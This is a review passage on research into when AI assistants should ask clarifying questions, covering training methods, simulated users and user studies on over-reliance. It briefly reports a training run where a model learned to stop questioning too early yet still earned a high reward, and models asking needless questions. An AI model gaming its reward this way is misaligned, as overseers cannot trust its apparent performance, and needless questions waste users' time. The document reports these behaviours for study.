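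*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also considers that the user may correct a wrong answer afterwards. Its program, REVOIR, compares the value of asking now with the value of answering now and perhaps receiving a correction. The researchers tested it on ambiguous factual questions with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. When simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method.

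REVOIR also did well on household tasks such as cooking an omelette for someone with unstated preferences. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. Giving a model more time to reason was no substitute for REVOIR. GPT-5.4-mini without REVOIR asked for very little clarification at any reasoning setting above low, and apparently used the extra reasoning to compose its answer.

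In the main test with corrections, though, the simulated user objected whenever an answer missed the intent. That corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where questions are least useful. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried an inattentive simulated user and found the program fairly robust, but they did not test it with people. If the program treated the tenant as someone who would spot the mistake, it would guess when it should ask.

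### Scoring a question by the answer it leads to

The rule can also shape training, so that a model doesn't have to do these calculations for every request. Zhang and colleagues judge a question by the answer that follows it. They start from factual questions for which human annotators found one or more acceptable answers, and treat each distinct answer as the one that a different user wanted. For the tenant's question, the method would work roughly like this:

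1. The model writes several clarifying questions and one direct answer, "two months".
2. Two simulated tenants, one in Leeds and one in Edinburgh, reply to each question.
3. The model answers each tenant in the light of their reply.
4. Software scores each question by the share of tenants who end up with the right answer. "Which country is the flat in?" scores two out of two. "How long have you lived there?" probably scores one out of two, as does the direct answer.
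5. Training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. A direct answer wins any tie, which discourages useless questions.

The researchers trained three small models this way and measured F1, a score that rewards giving the answers users expected and penalises giving others. Among models that always asked a question first, the new scoring raised F1 by 4 to 6 points over training with a standard reward model, which scored each question without information about what came next.

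Part of the benefit of asking may come from the experiment's set-up. Scores also rose on questions with only one correct answer, where there should be little to clarify. On these, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. But GPT-4, which played the user, had access to the expected answer, and its replies may have contained hints, because the researchers removed only those that contained the answer itself.

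The models were less successful at deciding when to ask. Given the choice, Llama 2 asked 56% of the time. Its decisions matched human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choice. It did somewhat better at answering directly when the question was clear and it could answer correctly (61.9%, compared with 55.4% for random choice).

The scoring could also encourage too many questions. It counts each distinct answer as one user, however rare, so the Edinburgh tenant counts as much as all the tenants in England. It also penalizes asking only by favoring the direct answer in a tie. In the earlier example, this amounts to setting *p* at 0.5 and the penalty for asking at almost zero.

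### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu and colleagues' training method, CollabLLM, looks further ahead and charges for the user's time. For each possible reply, another language model plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. Software then scores the result:

Reward = success at the task + engagement − penalty for length

A language model scores engagement, and a penalty increases with the amount of text, up to a limit. The reward for a reply is averaged over simulated continuations of the conversation. A clarifying question can therefore receive a higher reward than an immediate answer, because the reward takes into account the better answer that the question leads to.

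In simulated tests, CollabLLM improved task performance by an average of 18.5% compared with the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when that model was instructed to ask questions. The gains are relative, and the scores were low. For instance, success on coding problems rose from 11% to 13%.

The researchers also tried CollabLLM on a kind of task it had not been trained on, answering sometimes ambiguous questions about a passage.

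| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

Training made CollabLLM ask clarifying questions about three times as often, for both ambiguous and unambiguous requests. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common ambiguous requests are. If one request in ten were ambiguous, more than four in five of CollabLLM's clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

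Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues tested their model, CollabLLM, with people. They had 201 online workers write a blog post, personal statement or piece of creative writing with CollabLLM, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Participants also finished 15.6% faster with CollabLLM than with the model instructed to ask questions, which one participant described as asking "the same questions over and over". A CollabLLM user similarly complained about having to repeat information.

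These results are encouraging, but participants had to stay for at least eight turns, so the study could not show whether the questions would have made some people quit. Participants rated the documents and the conversation, but the researchers did not check whether the questions stopped anyone from accepting text that did not suit their purpose.

### Hiding details from the model

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, measure more directly how much missing information a model's questions recover. They took long descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, the small model Qwen3-8B, then questioned a simulated user who had the whole description but was supposed to reveal only what the assistant asked about. Finally,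 the assistant wrote a description for an image generator. Its reward was:

Reward = hidden details in the final description / all hidden details

The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforced the attempts that recovered more than the average. A detail that any model would guess appears in most attempts, so training does little to reinforce guessing it.

When allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%. The training therefore improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses. This is less clear from the results of the other two methods.

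But the training taught the assistants more about what to ask than when to stop. During training, the researchers set the number of questions equal to the number of hidden details. When the trained assistants could decide when to stop, they tended to stop too early, and the share of details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. Training with simulated users who lost patience brought no clear benefit, even in tests with impatient users.

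In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to recreate photographs by writing a prompt and answering up to 15 questions. They could stop whenever they liked.

| Average per photograph | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

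People got closer to the photograph with fewer questions and in less time, although each question was longer and needed a longer answer. The gain in similarity nearly doubled but is small on a scale where identical images score 1, and it is unclear whether a person would see the difference. As in the earlier picture-copying experiment, people had the target in front of them. Their first prompts had a median length of 74 words and still left out details that the assistant could usefully ask about. This supports the view that people need help noticing what they have omitted, even when the information is on the screen.

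### Coding assistants that ask

Programming is a convenient field for testing clarifying questions because software can check whether the final code works. But users may be unable to answer the questions that come up in programming.

Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, built a coding assistant in which a small classifier decides whether a request is clear enough. If it isn't, a model trained on about 10,000 synthetic examples asks for the missing details, and the classifier checks the request again after the user replies. In one example, a developer submitted an unfinished function with a note to fetch user data. The ordinary model explained what the function was for. The new assistant asked which data the function should return and what should happen if the request failed, then wrote the code.

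Undergraduate research assistants compared the trained model's questions with those of the same model without the extra training. They preferred the trained model's questions for precision in 68% of cases and for fit with the task in 45%. They also preferred its final answers in about 80% of cases. These figures are weak evidence about when to ask, because the researchers made sure that every prompt in the comparison of questions lacked detail. The requests were also synthetic rather than the raters' own, and the model was very small even by 2025 standards.

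In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed some of the information from real bug reports and had a coding agent try to fix the bugs. Before the agent started, a separate model could ask questions, which a simulated user answered from the full report.

| Source of the questions | Repairs that passed all tests | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – |
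| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI, the researchers' trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the full report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI closed three-quarters of the gap between the incomplete and complete reports. Its lead over GPT-5 was only three repairs out of 250, so the more meaningful result is that it matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its training rewarded questions that were specific to the fault, not already answered in the report, answerable by the user, and about the most useful kinds of information. Error messages, for example, seemed to help the agent more than descriptions of what the software should do.

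When the researchers removed the part of the reward that measured whether the user could answer, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's instructions with useless text. A user can supply an error message, but probably can't describe the internal state of a program. In one case, GPT-5 asked only questions whose answers weren't in the full report, while CLARITI asked none.

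The tenancy example assumed that the tenant could answer the question. Suppose instead that only a share *a* of tenants can, and the chatbot has to guess for the rest. If *p* is 0.9 and nobody notices wrong guesses, an immediate answer is worth 7 and asking is worth 6 + 3*a*, so asking is worthwhile only if more than a third of tenants can answer. Well over a third can answer "Which country is the flat in?", but that may not be true of "Is it an assured periodic tenancy?"

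### Needless questions and tired users

A model can ask often without clarifying anything. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested whether models could work out which object a user meant. An untrained model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart. The model scored lower overall than a system that never asked.

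Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each question improved the score but could also teach a model to stop asking too soon. In one training run, the model learned to answer after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three. It still earned a high reward, so a developer who looked only at the reward might miss the problem.

Measuring only accuracy can hide the fact that a model asks too many questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) found that Llama 4 Scout usually identified the right intent but took longer than necessary. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) proposes separate penalties for wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. The penalty for an irrelevant question starts low and grows as the user reveals more, since a flat penalty would push models back towards guessing.

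How much a question burdens the user also depends on what else they are doing. One question about a flat is a small interruption, but someone supervising several agents may face a queue of questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this case and points out that an agent can search for the missing fact itself, which leaves the person free to help with other tasks. An agent helping the tenant might find the lease in their saved documents, but it could not learn where they live from a web search.

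People seem to have limited patience for answering questions, even when they are paid. Participants in the image study could answer up to 15 questions per photograph and had a bonus to encourage effort, but the median was three. Some probably stopped because they had said enough. Either way, if a chatbot leaves its most important question until fifth, users will often stop answering before then.

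### Simulated users who are too helpful

All three training methods and most of the tests depend on language models that play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same customer service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information early and lacked real uncertainty, which inflated the agents' success rates. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while groups of people compared with one another scored about 93. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between simulated and real users in coding and writing tasks.

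A model trained with simulated users will probably overestimate how useful its clarifying questions will be. A simulated tenant will give the type of lease at once, but a real one may reply "not sure, the normal kind?" or ignore the question.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of simulated user affects the finished assistant. They trained copies of a small model with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. Training with a language model told to act as a user produced no detectable improvement, since people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, the figure rose to 58%. The training rewarded good conversations in general, not clarifying questions specifically. On a separate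 benchmark, the choice of simulator made the most difference in creative writing and no significant difference in maths or coding.

Simulated users are still good enough for some purposes, as both CollabLLM and the image assistant improved results for real people. The image simulator had the easier job of answering factual questions from a fixed description, and a question about where someone lives is probably closer to that than to creative writing. But simulators are a poor guide to how carefully people read the final answer, which also affects the value of a clarifying question. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying questions made people more satisfied but less inclined to check the answer.

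## Experiments on how clarification changes what users accept

A clarifying question can improve an answer and still lead to more misuse if people then read the answer less carefully. Research on teaching models to ask clarifying questions has focused mostly on answer quality. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng and colleagues compared what people accepted from an assistant that asked two questions before answering with what they accepted from one that asked none.

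### Two questions before the answer

Each of the 180 participants dealt with three of six everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, finding a flat in Chicago or planning a night in New York. An on-screen brief listed three firm requirements for each decision. In the smart lock scenario, the lock needed a keypad, it had to be installed within a week, and a neighbour had to be able to get in on eleven consecutive days to look after a cat. Participants pressed a button to send a prewritten request containing all three requirements.

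Half of them then received a reply of about 200 words, with one paragraph on each part of the decision. The other half first answered two questions about preferences the brief left open, such as whether they would rather fit the lock themselves or pay someone else, and then received a reply based on their choices.

Each participant received one reply that met all the requirements and two that each broke one of them. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might read that this would cost nothing but that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The brief beside the reply gave a one-week deadline. Participants could accept each reply as it stood or select paragraphs they wanted changed.

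| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, all replies | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct replies | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty replies | 39% | 52% |
| Gap between correct and faulty | 22 points | 24 points |
| Average time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who answered clarifying questions accepted more replies, both correct and faulty. The gap between the two acceptance rates, a rough measure of how well people told correct replies from faulty ones, barely changed. The ratio between the rates fell slightly, from 1.56 to 1.46. So the questions increased reliance without clearly improving people's judgment.

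The people who answered questions also felt better understood, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check. Their general trust in the assistant was not detectably different, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the change in behaviour.

Acceptance of a whole reply is a fairly crude measure, though, because people may reject a faulty reply without noticing the fault, for example because they wanted a livelier hotel. Objections of taste were more likely when the assistant asked no questions, since it then chose between the open options at random. People asked for a different option to suit their preferences in 19% of cases without questions, compared with 11% after questions.

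Two narrower measures avoid most of this problem. People accepted the faulty paragraph itself more often (66%, up from 57%) and named the fault in a smaller share of faulty replies (30%, down from 38%), but neither difference was statistically significant. The evidence that questions made people miss more faults overall is therefore weaker than the rise from 39% to 52% suggests.

### Faults in the topics the assistant asked about

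A comparison within the group that answered questions gives a clearer result. For each of these participants, one fault was in a topic the assistant had asked about, and the other was in the topic it had not asked about.

| | No questions | Questions, fault in another topic | Questions, fault in a topic asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole reply | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Accepted the faulty paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
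| Named the fault | 38% | 37% | 23% |

People who got questions from the assistant accepted more faulty paragraphs than people who got none, and nearly all of the difference came from topics the assistant had raised. On other topics, the two groups caught faults about equally often.

Something similar could happen to the tenant in Edinburgh. Suppose they say they need the flat until the end of February, and the chatbot asks whether they would rather give notice by email or by post. They choose email, and the chatbot writes one giving 22 February as the leaving date. The tenant sees that the chatbot used the format they chose and may not check the date against what they said earlier.

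Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first, from grounding theory, is that answering a question and seeing the answer used is evidence of having been understood, so the topic feels settled. The second is personalisation. People skim a paragraph that follows their own choice because it looks like a good fit, whereas the paragraph on the remaining topic followed a random choice and may have attracted more attention. Under both explanations, people would miss more faults in the topics the assistant asked about, so the experiment cannot separate them. The researchers suspect both contribute. They also mention familiarity, since people who have already thought about a topic can read about it faster.

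Whether personalisation or grounding is responsible matters for design. A chatbot that tailors its answers from saved notes, without asking anything, should have the same effect if personalisation is responsible, but not if grounding is. An experiment could test this by giving one group tailored replies without questions and asking another group questions but ignoring their answers, although the second group would probably notice.

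Participants sometimes accepted faulty paragraphs even when they said they had noticed a problem. At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had accepted the paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had spotted the specific fault, 90% of those where they had only suspected that something was wrong, and 92% of those where they had noticed nothing. A vague suspicion seems to have made very little difference to what people accepted, though these answers relied on memory, and hindsight may have led participants to overstate what they had noticed.

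The decisions had no real consequences, and people spending their own money might check more. The researchers also never mentioned errors when they gave the instructions. The faults differed from misreadings, because the assistant broke a requirement it had received. A missing fact would be harder to catch in one respect, since users would have no list on the screen to compare the reply with.

### How many faults must the questions prevent?

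Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of faulty replies at two out of three in both groups. This was necessary to compare fairly how people judge replies, but it removed the main benefit of asking for clarification, which should be fewer mistakes by the assistant. The experiment therefore does not show that clarification does more harm than good.

The figures can still give a rough idea of how large the benefit would have to be. The following calculation is the author's, not the researchers'. Fewer faulty replies get through only if:

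Faulty replies with questions × 0.52 < faulty replies without questions × 0.39

People accept 39% of faulty replies when the assistant asks no questions and 52% when it does, so questions have to cut the number of faulty replies by more than a quarter (0.39 / 0.52 = 0.75) before people accept fewer of them. For example, if an assistant gets 40 replies in 100 wrong without questions, people accept about 16 of them. With questions, it has to get fewer than 30 wrong to bring that number down.

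The threshold depends on which acceptance rates are used to calculate it. It rises to 35% if every fault is in a topic the assistant asked about, and drops to 9% if every fault is elsewhere. It is 14% if the calculation uses acceptance of the faulty paragraph instead of the whole reply. All these figures come from a few hundred judgments of invented cases, so they are not suitable targets for a real product.

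The assistant's questions can prevent a quarter of the faults only if missing information causes at least a quarter of them. In the tenant's case, one question about the country might remove most of the errors. Bug repair looks less promising. The best question-asking model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested cut failed repairs by about 19%, from 77.6% to 63.2%. But programmers can run tests, which might stop them from accepting a bad repair.

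Counting only accepted faults also leaves out the correct replies that people would otherwise have sent back. Suppose 20 replies in 100 are faulty and the questions prevent none of these faults. At the rates in the experiment, people would accept 12 more correct replies and about 2.6 more faulty ones. That would be worthwhile for dinner reservations, but not where a missed fault does more than about five times as much harm as needlessly revising a correct reply. A missed fault in a notice to a landlord could easily do that much harm.

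### Stating the assumption

A chatbot can state its assumptions instead of asking a clarifying question. *Specifications* (2024) gives an example very close to "In England, two months". If a user asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris, a model could reply with the *flying* time between Venice, *Italy*, and Paris, *France*. A user who meant to take the train would see the mismatch immediately.

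Software can do the same for longer outputs. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a tool that lists the assumptions in AI-written code and links each one to the lines it affects, so a developer can change an assumption and update only those lines. The evaluation covers 180 programming tasks and measures how well the tool finds assumptions and revises code, but not whether developers notice the wrong assumptions.

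The closest thing to a test with people is a study of data analysis, *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Of the participants' 301 prompts, 36 corrected an assumption the AI had made. The researchers then built two tools that let users see and edit the AI's assumptions. One showed the assumptions step by step alongside the code, and the other showed them all at the start, followed by a plan and then the code.

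Eighteen people tried both tools and an ordinary chat version on tasks with hidden problems. For example, an AI asked for the top-rated Nivea products would miss some if it overlooked Nivea's sub-brands. In 31 of 108 attempts, people said they had finished while a problem remained.

| | Ordinary chat | All assumptions first | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Declared finished with a problem remaining | 13 | 10 | 8 |

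The difference was in the hoped-for direction but not significant, and 18 people are too few to rule out a useful effect. Participants felt more in control with the new tools and found checking easier. This is encouraging but not sufficient evidence of a benefit, because people in the clarification experiment also felt better served while checking less. Participants felt overwhelmed when they were shown all the assumptions at once.

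This experiment also did not quite compare stated assumptions with hidden ones, because participants' comments suggest that the chat version displayed assumptions too, though users could not edit them. One participant said that with fixed assumptions they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". If that reaction is common, a chatbot might do better to put "England" in a box the tenant can change than in a sentence.

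In the earlier example, the assistant could ask which country the tenant lived in or state the assumption that the flat was in England. With a 90% chance that the assumption was right, stating it was slightly better, but only because the example supposed that 90% of tenants with flats elsewhere would notice the mistake. With the same invented values, asking is better if fewer than about 71% notice. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people said they had noticed the specific fault in only 40% to 50% of faulty replies. The word "England" at the start of a short answer should be easier to spot than a delivery time in the middle of a paragraph, so tenants would probably notice more often than that, but this doesn't justify assuming 90%.

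### Showing several answers

A chatbot can also answer more than one version of the question. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) suggests a control that switches between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives". *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trains a model to list several interpretations in a single reply, each with its own answer. The tenant would see two months for England and 28 days for Scotland, and could choose between them without sending another message.

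Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, tested how people respond to multiple answers, though not to multiple interpretations of a prompt. They asked 252 people to read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly said the United Kingdom and others said Germany. When the passages disagreed, people thought less of the AI's abilities but scored better on questions about what they had read. The benefit was greatest with two passages, and three seemed to be too many.

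The scores measured comprehension, not whether readers accepted the right answer. A reader who sees both "United Kingdom" and "Germany" knows that something is wrong but may not be able to tell which is right. Alternative readings should be easier to use, because the tenant already knows which country the flat is in. The finding about three passages is a reason to keep the list short, but someone still has to decide which readings to include, since a list that covered only England and Wales would not help a tenant in Edinburgh.

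### Editable plans

An agent that shows its plan before acting seems to give users a chance to catch a misunderstanding. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5. The six simulated tasks included exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each action as it happened, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

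The researchers asked whether participants trusted the plan and compared their answers with its quality. Trust matched quality about half the time in every group, so letting people edit made no difference. It matched 75% to 97% of the time on the three tasks with good initial plans, but only 3% to 27% of the time on the three with flawed plans. Most people apparently trusted whatever plan they had, as long as it looked plausible.

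Editing improved one of the flawed plans a little and made another worse. It also lowered the average scores of all three good plans from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The group that could edit plans and check actions completed 56% of the tasks correctly, against 54% for the group that could do neither, and found the work more demanding.

The set-up partly explains this. In the currency task, the plan was flawed because it put two transactions in one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. The tutorial explained this rule, but it is a software quirk that has little to do with what the user wanted. GPT-3.5 was also already well behind the leading models in 2025.

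Checking individual actions helped in one case, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary for Japan that did not match the request. Success rose from between 3% and 6% to over 20% when people could step in. A person can compare an itinerary with what they asked for, but may not be able to do the same with a plan. If the tenant's agent proposed to "work out the notice period, write the letter and email the landlord", the tenant would have no reason to object, because the plan would not show that the agent had assumed the wrong country. A draft of the letter would at least show the leaving date.

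### Disclaimers, sources and contradictions

Product designers often prefer measures that require less effort from users. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* reports a trial of three such measures with 400 people. Participants answered difficult logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw a standing disclaimer that included the words "I may not have complete information about your context". Another saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A third saw the argument for an answer without the answer.

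In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) instead varied what came with an answer. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no factual questions each, with replies from an imaginary assistant that was wrong half the time. Some replies included an explanation, some three links to sources, some both and some neither.

The table shows the share of right and wrong advice that people followed. The logic figures cover only cases where people initially disagreed with the advice.

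| | Right advice | Wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logic questions** | | | |
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| **Factual questions** | | | |
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 5 points |
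| With both | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

The negative gaps arise because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones. The changes between rows are more informative than the values themselves.

The disclaimer did best on the logic questions, where it was the only one of the three interventions to significantly improve the ratio of good reliance to bad. That result was only just significant (p = 0.04) in a trial with many comparisons, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the bean jars. The researchers also expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer that appears on every answer. Leaving out the answer made people more independent, but with the bean jars it nearly doubled the relative time they spent on the advice, and on the most sensitive measure it cut their use of good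 estimates from 91% to 67%.

In the factual trial, explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, much as clarifying questions did. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the assistant was wrong, people got the question right 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they had links but ignored them. This difference may exist because more careful people clicked more. The links also led to real pages about the right question, which a chatbot that has misread the request would probably not provide.

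Explanations and sources also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the reply was correct, people wanted to ask one 71% of the time if it had neither, 28% if it had an explanation, 34% if it had sources and 13% if it had both. Much of this drop is welcome, because satisfied people have less to ask. But people also wanted to ask fewer follow-ups when the answer was wrong, and a question such as "Is that true in Scotland?" might help a tenant discover a wrong assumption.

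Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it did not. The researchers did not plant these contradictions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference.

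### Checking after the answer

Zheng and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the benefits of clarifying questions without making users scrutinize answers less, but have not tested them. An assistant could show which requirements it has checked and which parts of its answer depend on assumptions. They warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make people even less likely to look at it. The assistant could also ask a question after answering, such as whether the proposed schedule meets the user's deadline. That would take time, and people might click through it as they do with other confirmation boxes.

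Their most practical idea may be to have the system check its work more carefully on the topics it has asked about, since people check those least. A second pass over the smart lock reply could compare the two-week delivery with the one-week deadline, because both are in the text. It could also catch a leaving date that conflicts with what the tenant said. But it could not reveal that the flat is in Edinburgh if the tenant never mentioned it, so the system would still need to ask a good question first.
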